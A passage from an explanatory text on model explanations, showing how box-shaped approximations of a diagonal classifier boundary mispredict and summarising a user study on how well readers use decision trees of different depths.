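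The boxes in the unit square have the same weakness. With five boxes, the one between x₁ = 0.4 and x₁ = 0.6 is 0.5 high. If an input has x₁ = 0.42 and we lower its x₂ from 0.55 to 0.49, it enters the box, so the description predicts a change of class. The classifier still gives it the negative class, because x₂ remains greater than x₁.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed an initial comprehension test, so the study is less informative about people who find such descriptions difficult. Among those who passed, predictions were not significantly worse with trees that had three levels of tests than with trees that had two. A tree with three levels has at most eight regions, so the result does not show whether readers could use the 25 boxes needed for the diagonal.
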